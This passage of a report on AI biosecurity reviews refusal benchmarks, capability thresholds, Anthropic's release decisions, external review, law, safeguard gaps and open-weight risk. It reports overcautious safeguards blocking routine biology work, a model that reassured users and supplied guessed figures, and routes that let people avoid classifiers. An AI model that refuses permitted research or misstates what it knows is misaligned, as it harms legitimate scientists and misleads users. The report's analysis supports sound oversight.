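Safeguards may also block too much because they react to alarming words instead of dangerous purposes. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared how often models refused routine biology tasks with how often they refused tasks that concealed a hazard. Models that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91 (the maximum is 1). LatchBio concludes that the wording triggered both kinds of refusal. That is plausible, since the routine tasks contained many words that might set off a safeguard. But the correlation would be similar if some developers had made their models more cautious about everything.

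The problem returned with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. On 29 October, it answered 37.3% of BioTIER's legitimate prompts, about half as many as the most restrictive of the 52 models in the original study. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing almost every hazardous prompt. Anthropic had therefore been blocking many legitimate questions without any measurable gain on this benchmark, although the stricter setting might have been harder to jailbreak, which BioTIER does not test.

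### For and against trusted access

Better classifiers cannot entirely solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request. Trusted access lets a developer use information from outside the conversation, such as who the person is, where they work and who supervises them. The developer can then keep strict limits for the public while still letting the model help vetted scientists.

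Developers want to make this work because the potential benefits are large. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports research that the company did with a combination of its Mythos and Opus models, when its most capable model blocked users from doing life science research. Anthropic has since opened its Life Sciences Verification Program, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life science researchers to apply for advanced capabilities through the program. OpenAI has also said that it can reserve the most sensitive biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted users.

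*BioTIER* lists several obstacles to vetting users: people may share their login details or impersonate someone else, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and confirming someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. An insider at a well-equipped laboratory could pass every identity and employment check, and may also have materials and skills that a novice lacks. Wrongly approving such a person could therefore be more dangerous than a mistake by a public classifier. Employment checks could also exclude legitimate researchers at small or little-known institutions.

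*BioTIER* recommends opening only the middle tier to verified scientists, and only with supervision by their institutions. The most dangerous tier would stay closed to almost everyone. Even for verified scientists, developers could keep extra restrictions on questions about the most tightly regulated pathogens. This would reduce the damage from a stolen account or a dishonest applicant, but some researchers who work on dangerous pathogens would still not get the help they need. Developers would also have to keep monitoring approved accounts, because a check at the time of application cannot detect whether the person's intentions later change or someone else starts using the login.

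## How does a test result become a decision, and who checks it?

AI companies publish policies that link test results to decisions about whether to release a model and with what protections. These policies set capability thresholds in advance and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. A threshold usually describes in words what a model could help someone do, so someone has to judge from test scores, trials and expert opinions whether the model has reached it. That person normally works for the company that built the model.

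### How the companies' thresholds compare

Most companies describe two levels of danger. The first row of the table summarises the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The other rows summarise the frameworks the companies published in 2025.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Replaces scarce experts for a well-resourced team that wants a new chemical or biological weapon |
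| OpenAI | "High": gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat | "Critical": helps an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat |
| Google DeepMind | An alert level that serves as an early warning | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, in any of the four domains |
| Meta | "High": helps significantly towards a catastrophic attack without making it possible | "Critical": makes possible a catastrophic attack that would not otherwise be feasible |
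| Amazon | Gives expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert reliably make and use a CBRN weapon | None |

A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Google's and Amazon's thresholds include radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's do not. Amazon's also combines several conditions, so its trial separately measured the quality of the model's instruction, the uplift it gave, and the chance that a plan would succeed. If Amazon had used only the first condition, the model would have exceeded the limit in all four domains instead of one.

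Companies also differ in what they require when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a Critical model, it requires them during development as well, since someone could steal or misuse an unreleased model. Under Meta's framework, a High model stays inside the company until Meta has reduced the risk, and development stops if Meta cannot make a Critical model safer.

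None of these policies quantifies words such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". The baseline can matter as much as the wording. Anthropic suggests judging its higher threshold against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each model were compared with the previous one instead, a series of small increases could produce a dangerous model without any single release crossing the threshold.

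### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests that the company specified in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks and could be stricter than the real danger justified. The change also moved the burden of proof, so that a lack of evidence that a model was safe would be enough reason to add protections, even without evidence that it was dangerous.

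Claude Opus 4 was the first important case, in May 2025. Anthropic's planning trial did not prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, but the company concluded in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule this out. It released the model under protections it calls ASL-3, which combine safeguards such as classifiers and bug bounties with security measures against theft of the model.

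A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate requests they block. The safeguards are worth having when

*p × H > C*, or *p > C / H*.

If the harm from a dangerous model would be 20 times the cost of safeguards, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. A company that added safeguards only when a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would leave them off one with a 40% chance of being dangerous.

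The result of the calculation changes when safeguards are more burdensome. Blocking almost every biology question, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5, hinders legitimate users far more than blocking a few narrow topics, so it takes a higher probability of danger to justify it. No set of tests can reduce the probability to zero, so in practice "we cannot rule it out" has to mean that the company cannot show the probability is low enough. Anthropic's policy does not specify how low that is.

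Critics pointed out that several other models from spring 2025 were in a similar position to Opus 4. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and no published result clearly ruled out a worrying level of ability. Anthropic's case for giving Sonnet 4 lighter protections depended largely on the planning trial, and the company published little about why it chose the acceptable limit it did. A precautionary rule protects the public only if companies apply it consistently, and outsiders could not tell from the published evidence whether they had.

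### Why Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic explains in footnotes that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and that the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need could number in the hundreds.

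The current wording of CB-2 dates from 26 May 2026. The test is now whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, rather than whether it could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic says in its policy change log that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, part of a service that records changes in company documents, reports that Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification, not a change of substance.

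There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Almost any good research assistant significantly helps an expert team by finding papers and saving time, so the old wording could have covered models that don't help with the hardest problems. If a shortage of top specialists is what prevents new weapons, a threshold based on whether a model can replace them is closer to the real danger. The new wording also gives testers something more definite to look for.

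But replacing a specialist is a more demanding standard than helping one, and a model that falls short of it could still help a team that already has a capable specialist. This difference affected a decision in June 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", but placed it below CB-2 because it was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. Under the old wording, the finding about expert teams would have made it much harder to say that the model fell short.

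The revision made less practical difference than this suggests, because Anthropic added protections anyway. It called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. It therefore added classifiers for advanced biology to the public version and offered the full abilities only to vetted users. These measures are close to the main step its policy prescribes for a model that does cross CB-2, which is to extend ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses. Anthropic also promises in the policy to identify the most worrying paths to a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them.

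gentic.news, an AI news site, argues that the gap between the formal verdict and what Anthropic did exposes a flaw in this kind of policy. If a model counts as below a threshold until the evidence shows otherwise, gaps in measurement will favour the verdict "not crossed". The site proposes intermediate warning levels, which would require a response to weaker evidence. Google's alert level is an existing example. For Mythos 5, an intermediate level would have turned Anthropic's voluntary precautions into something its policy required.

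### What Anthropic decided about its latest models

In September 2026, Anthropic faced the same question with Claude Mythos 5.1, whose public version is Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but doesn't claim certainty. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These results had little effect on the decision, because the company already applied CB-1 protections to less capable models.

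The decision about CB-2 relied much more on people. Experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, tended to settle on the same design however they phrased the request, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of the figures it supplied were guesses. Knowledgeable users usually caught these errors, but others built them into their plans. For the first time, Anthropic also asked some of its own science fellows to take part. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but the experts rated the plans as only marginally feasible.

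Anthropic concluded that a model with these weaknesses could not replace a leading specialist, but it admitted some uncertainty and kept the extra biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5.

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but objected to several parts of how Anthropic reached its verdict. The decision depended on the opinions of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemistry. Their work is slow, and a company may have less time for it as models improve faster. The reviewers recommended recruiting more experts and developing automated tests aimed at the hardest steps.

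They also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours for a biological design task. The model had two hours of access to tools and a limit of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That many tokens cost about $50 at the public price, while two or three hours of a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, so Anthropic could check this by repeating the test with larger limits.

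The reviewers' most serious concern was that nobody outside Anthropic had publicly assessed its conclusion about chemical and biological risk. METR assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, but the outsiders who helped with biology mainly designed tests, took part in them and graded the results. An outsider can grade a plan accurately without seeing, or agreeing with, the argument that the model is below the threshold.

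Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model did not cross CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's results from two research-planning exercises. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it; the equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was.

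Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company weighs the evidence and reaches the same decision. He doubts that this method will catch a sudden improvement in advance. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring, but a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic would act at 5, at 8 or only at 10. Stating the limit before the next round of tests would make it harder for the company to move it afterwards, even unintentionally.

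Some decisions rely on a comparison with an earlier model instead of a full new assessment. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, so it used the same protections as for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Such comparisons save time, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Finding Opus 5 no riskier than Mythos 5 also does not by itself justify giving it lighter safeguards, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to the public only with additional biology safeguards.

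### Who makes the decision inside the company

At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether it is adequate. They must report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint board members and whose own members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when a major part of the argument is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

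Under the policy, at least 200 employees must see the complete version of each general risk report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

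Those employees work for Anthropic, which earns money by releasing models and can change its own rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic made its most important change in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

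Anthropic justifies this by arguing that one company's restraint could make things worse. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but every company can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them has to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do.

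For models that cross CB-2, Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the industry than it promises itself. It recommends security roughly equal to level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, which would stop most attacks by the most capable state hackers, but promises only ASL-3 protections. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. The company did not think such states were making this a priority.

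### What outside testers can and cannot check

Developers bring in outside organisations mostly for expertise they lack themselves. For Mythos 5.1, the consultancy Frontier Design Group ran a planning exercise, and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, helped with the automated design tests. Anthropic says outside testers' findings contribute to its judgements about risk and its decisions about release.

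Such testers can find serious problems, as SecureBio did with the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. But the developer decides which version they receive, how long they can test it and whether to act on what they find. A tester that depends on a developer for income or future access may also hesitate to publish damaging findings, even if nobody asks it to stay silent.

Reviewing a risk report requires more independence than running a test. Under Anthropic's rules, neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers can have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with its staff. They receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish their disagreements and say whether the company withheld too much from the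 public.

However, Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not trigger one. The trust gained the power to request a review in April 2026, and Anthropic says it wants to make outside reviews a regular practice. SecureBio has already reviewed one of its risk reports, so a similar assessment of a single model's biological risks should be feasible.

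Government institutes do not depend on developers for money, and some of their staff can see classified information. The UK AI Security Institute also writes its own tests. Its US counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a joint report that covered its biological abilities. They had access because Anthropic agreed to it. Institutes tend to publish less about their most sensitive results, so the public often learns that a test took place but not what it found.

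The British institute also tested Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz discusses the institute's work among the system card's results on alignment, which concern how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Readers should check which risk an outside tester examined, because a well-known organisation that contributed to one part of a system card did not necessarily endorse the rest.

Secrecy matters most for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. A company's staff therefore cannot write a realistic test or even be sure whether a model's answer is right. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, can do both. It began testing Claude models in 2024 and also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier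 for conversations about nuclear weapons, which sorted 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests announced in 2025.

That figure describes a safeguard, but the agency has not published how much the models know about nuclear weapons. A detailed account might reveal secrets by confirming which of the models' answers were right. The public therefore has to trust the agency's judgement, although the agency knows far more about the subject than any private tester.

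### What a published report should contain

STREAM, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, is an attempt to let outsiders judge a test without revealing anything dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It applies to chemical and biological question sets and other automated tests, and its criteria fall into six groups:

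- which threat the test concerns, and what result would show that a worrying ability was present or absent
- how the developer built and scored the test
- which version of the model it used, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the best performance
- the results, with their uncertainty
- how people performed on the same test, or why a comparison with people was not suitable
- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed

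The last group, which covers the question Mowshowitz raised about Mythos 5.2, is the most useful for checking a decision. A developer should state which results would prove its conclusion wrong and whether it wrote them down before testing. It should also say how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, because a careful analysis in a system card is less convincing if the release date left no time to act on it.

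Some of this information, such as a dangerous question with the model's answer, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party. The public would then know that someone without a stake in the release had seen the evidence. This works only if the third party says what it checked, because confirming that a test exists is much weaker than confirming that it supports the conclusion.

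STREAM assesses how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a poor test, or could run a good test and report it badly. In the comparison of reports from spring 2025, all three developers left out much of the recommended information, so readers could not tell whether the tests were good. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a reason not to rely on a company's own account of its safety.

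### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the most extensive legal duties. Under its AI Act, they cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

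The Act does not specify which biological tests to run or what score is too high. A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail. Every signatory must assess four kinds of risk, including CBRN, and must generally use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission can use the code as a guide when judging whether the company's own approach is good enough.

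Companies still have a lot of freedom under these rules. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, identifies three resulting problems. Companies use such different methods and baselines that regulators can hardly compare their results. Companies also pay less attention to special arrangements such as trusted access than to ordinary public release. And regulators learn little about how a company monitors and responds to biological risks before and after a model becomes available.

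GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. Companies should:

- test the biological risks of the versions they give to trusted users
- set up procedures for monitoring models after release, passing warnings to the right people and reporting incidents
- report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
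- report uplift in a standard format

If thresholds had been linked to responses, regulators could have compared Anthropic's precautions for Mythos 5 with a published commitment. A standard format for reporting uplift would help because a multiple and a gain in percentage points can rank the same trials differently. Companies cannot put all of the recommendations into practice alone, since some depend on the EU's AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the code.

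California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on each new frontier model when they release it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model's expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

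This definition covers more than Anthropic's voluntary policy, which leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic handles its legal duties in California and the EU in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Promises to the US federal government are voluntary. In 2023, leading developers told the White House that they would have staff and outsiders test their models before release, including for biological, chemical and radiological risks. Those promises set no threshold, specified no test and carried no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that publicly promised a safety test and then skipped it could still face legal action, though only if someone found out.

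## How can a tested model still be misused?

People reach a model by several routes, including the public app, the interface that other businesses use to build products, trusted-access programmes, and the platforms on which contractors rate its answers. Each route can have different safeguards. A test result covers one version of a model, in one configuration, on one route, so it can be correct while someone misuses the same model by another route.

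Even when a test covers the right route, a good result may also depend on who carried out the attack. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the people who had taken part in its bug bounties since April. Both tried to get past three generations of its biological classifiers on the same eight questions. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question and equalled it in the other, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic's staff may know things about the classifiers that outsiders don't, but a bounty that few people win is still weaker evidence of security if an attacker can automate the search. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

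### Eleven months without classifiers

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had left one way of using its models unprotected for almost a year. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use these judgements in training. Anthropic released its first model with biological classifiers in May 2025 but did not apply them to the contractors' conversations until April 2026.

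The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to models without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

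The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no warnings, just as if nobody had asked anything dangerous. Outside testers were attacking the classifiers on other routes during this period, but even if the classifiers had stopped every attack, those tests would not have revealed that the contractors' traffic was not protected by them.

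After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same system | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
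| Other conversations | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Its main reason, as summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, was that serious help with a biological weapon would require repeated conversations over weeks. Most of the contractors' conversations were short.

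This is good evidence against widespread misuse but less conclusive about a single careful attacker. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges with the models, so someone could have got a lot of help from many short conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also argues that one conversation could be enough for an attacker who lacks only one thing.

Misuse is hardest to rule out in the red-teaming transcripts, because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions and an attacker among them would have looked normal. If none of the 30 transcripts that staff read was concerning, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 9% of the 378 were, but that could still be more than 30 transcripts. The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed a worrying message, which the published accounts don't report.

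Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. That report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, but did not account for the contractors' platforms. Anthropic has now revised the February rating to low because it found the gap, rather than an attack. It said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The August report also raised the separate rating for harm from models that act against their developer's intentions from very low to low, for unrelated reasons.

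In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a second failure involving contractors. A few of them had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's files. Mowshowitz reports that the company checked the logs and considered the risk low.

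Both failures let people avoid the classifiers rather than defeat them, and Mowshowitz suspects that many future claims of having beaten a classifier will turn out to be of this kind. Jailbreak tests cannot find these gaps. A developer could look for them by keeping a list of every route to each model and regularly testing each route with a request that the classifiers should block. The Next Web notes that no other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may still have such gaps, which they may not have looked for or may have chosen not to disclose.

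### Five cases of uncertain intent

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. As far as the company knows, no other private company has published such evidence from its own platform. All five cases involved working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

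The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposal was for gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. This kind of research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

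Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform hid its users' locations and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks involved, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Claude's classifiers had worked, but they could not stop the scientists from getting an answer elsewhere.

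In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Knowing this could help health authorities recognise a natural strain that might cause a pandemic, but it could also help someone create such a strain. The experiments also carry a risk of accidents. The researcher worked at a credible institution but concealed their location and identity from Anthropic.

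Anthropic's classifiers limited this researcher to its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Anthropic had given Sonnet 4 lighter protections largely because of its planning trial. That trial measured help with acquiring a weapon and was a poor guide to how much the model could help a scientist's research programme.

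The third case involved a reseller that gave more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour for a state-associated laboratory that planned to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the request. The same understanding would equally help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

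The last two cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher, in a state-supported programme, used Claude to build a collection of venom components and software to optimise them. The goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some components came from toxins under export controls because they could be used as weapons. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, also with largely medical aims, and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

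The classifiers allowed most of the work on toxins, as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were experts working on new molecules. The classifiers could have passed every test of what they were designed to do, and all of this work would still have gone ahead.

Anthropic banned the users it identified in these cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It presents the cases as evidence that institutions linked to worrying states are evading its controls to do dual-use research, not that Claude is about to make a biological attack possible.

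The cases are also a poor guide to who misuses models most often. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's main danger was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states. None of the five cases involved a novice, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and a novice whose openly dangerous request a classifier blocks at once would not be very notable.

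### Why legitimate and harmful research look alike

Misuse is hard to prevent largely because the same science can serve both weapons and medicine. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraine. When someone asks a model how such a toxin works, there is no way to tell from the question which use they have in mind.

A user's stated purpose doesn't help much either. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated people, since more capable attackers disguise theirs. Some scientists may not know the real purpose of their work. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher could describe their intentions honestly and still be contributing to a weapon.

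The people and programs that monitor a model can use information that the model lacks, such as a user's institution, other conversations and attempts to hide. These were the main reasons for suspicion in the five cases, but each can have an innocent explanation. Military institutes also develop vaccines, and researchers may keep a report vague to protect unpublished results. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for harmless work.

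Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Some had notable potential for misuse, but most were ordinary civilian science, so treating every hidden user as a threat would have produced many false alarms.

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It could establish the breach without deciding what the research was for. But the same work by someone in a permitted country would not have broken those rules.

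Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted-access programmes, supported by records that let it look for patterns across many requests. The platform in the first case used a service that kept no such records. Requiring records has a drawback, because some customers have good reasons to choose services without them, such as protecting patients' data or trade secrets. Vetting might not have stopped the researcher in the bird flu case, who belonged to a credible institution, unless the developer had also judged the purpose of the research programme.

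### When the developer has no control

Everything above depends on the model running on the developer's own computers or a partner's, where the developer can ban an account, repair a classifier or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Users can then switch off any external filters and retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer has no way of knowing.

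The length of the public's exposure matters as much as the loss of control. Suppose a developer discovers three months after release that its model is more dangerous than the tests suggested. If the model is closed, the developer can restrict it and limit the exposure to three months. If it is open and stays useful to attackers for three years, the exposure lasts 12 times as long.

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but not by much. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that they were six months to a year behind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated that estimate. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind. The gap depends on the task. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 and about as high as Google's Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning tests.

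With a gap of this size, governments and laboratories have only a short warning. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and thought that, without safeguards, the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons. If open-weight models are also six months to a year behind in that kind of work, a comparable one would appear between December 2026 and June 2027. But the estimate of the gap is for general ability, and the gap in advanced biology could be larger or smaller.

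One test from 2025 suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed models was small. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models that August, OpenAI examined how well they would resist tampering. The larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best open-weight and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Like other question sets, this one did not measure what people could do in a laboratory.

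Some developers may be closing the gap through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have done this to Claude without permission since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, whose Qwen series includes open-weight models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology even when the copied exchanges contained little biology. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping these competitors, but the warning about safeguards would apply to distillation by anyone.

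### What tests can still do for open models

Testing before release is harder for an open model than for a closed one because an open release is permanent. The developer needs to know what the model could do after other people have altered it, given it better tools and worked with it for years. Testing only the version with its refusals in place would mostly measure those refusals, which an attacker can remove.

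A common approach is to compare a new model with models that people can already download. Meta compared its Code World Model with three such open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. The new model did no better than the others overall on the chemical and biological tests, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk.

The argument is reasonable for a small model designed for programming. But it can only show that a release adds little to the existing danger, which could still be large. OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities available to the public, so matching it does not prove that a model is safe. Meta's tests also left out retraining for harmful purposes.

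Before releasing a more capable model, developers could do that retraining themselves, with help from biologists, and compare the result with existing open models and with a fixed limit. A well-funded group could study the released files for years, so a test that assumes an amateur with a week would be a poor basis for releasing them.

If the results are worrying, the developer can keep the files private and let people use the model only on the developer's computers, where safeguards and monitoring still work. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting an open release is one of the strongest safeguards. But Zhang notes that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release.

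Open release also lets researchers examine the model, adapt it and use it without depending on a large company. They lose these benefits if a developer withholds the files unnecessarily. Deciding whether to release the files is hard because testing rarely gives a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that is unsure about a closed model can release it with extra protections and strengthen them later, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide while still unsure and cannot withdraw the files once they are released.

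### Biological design tools

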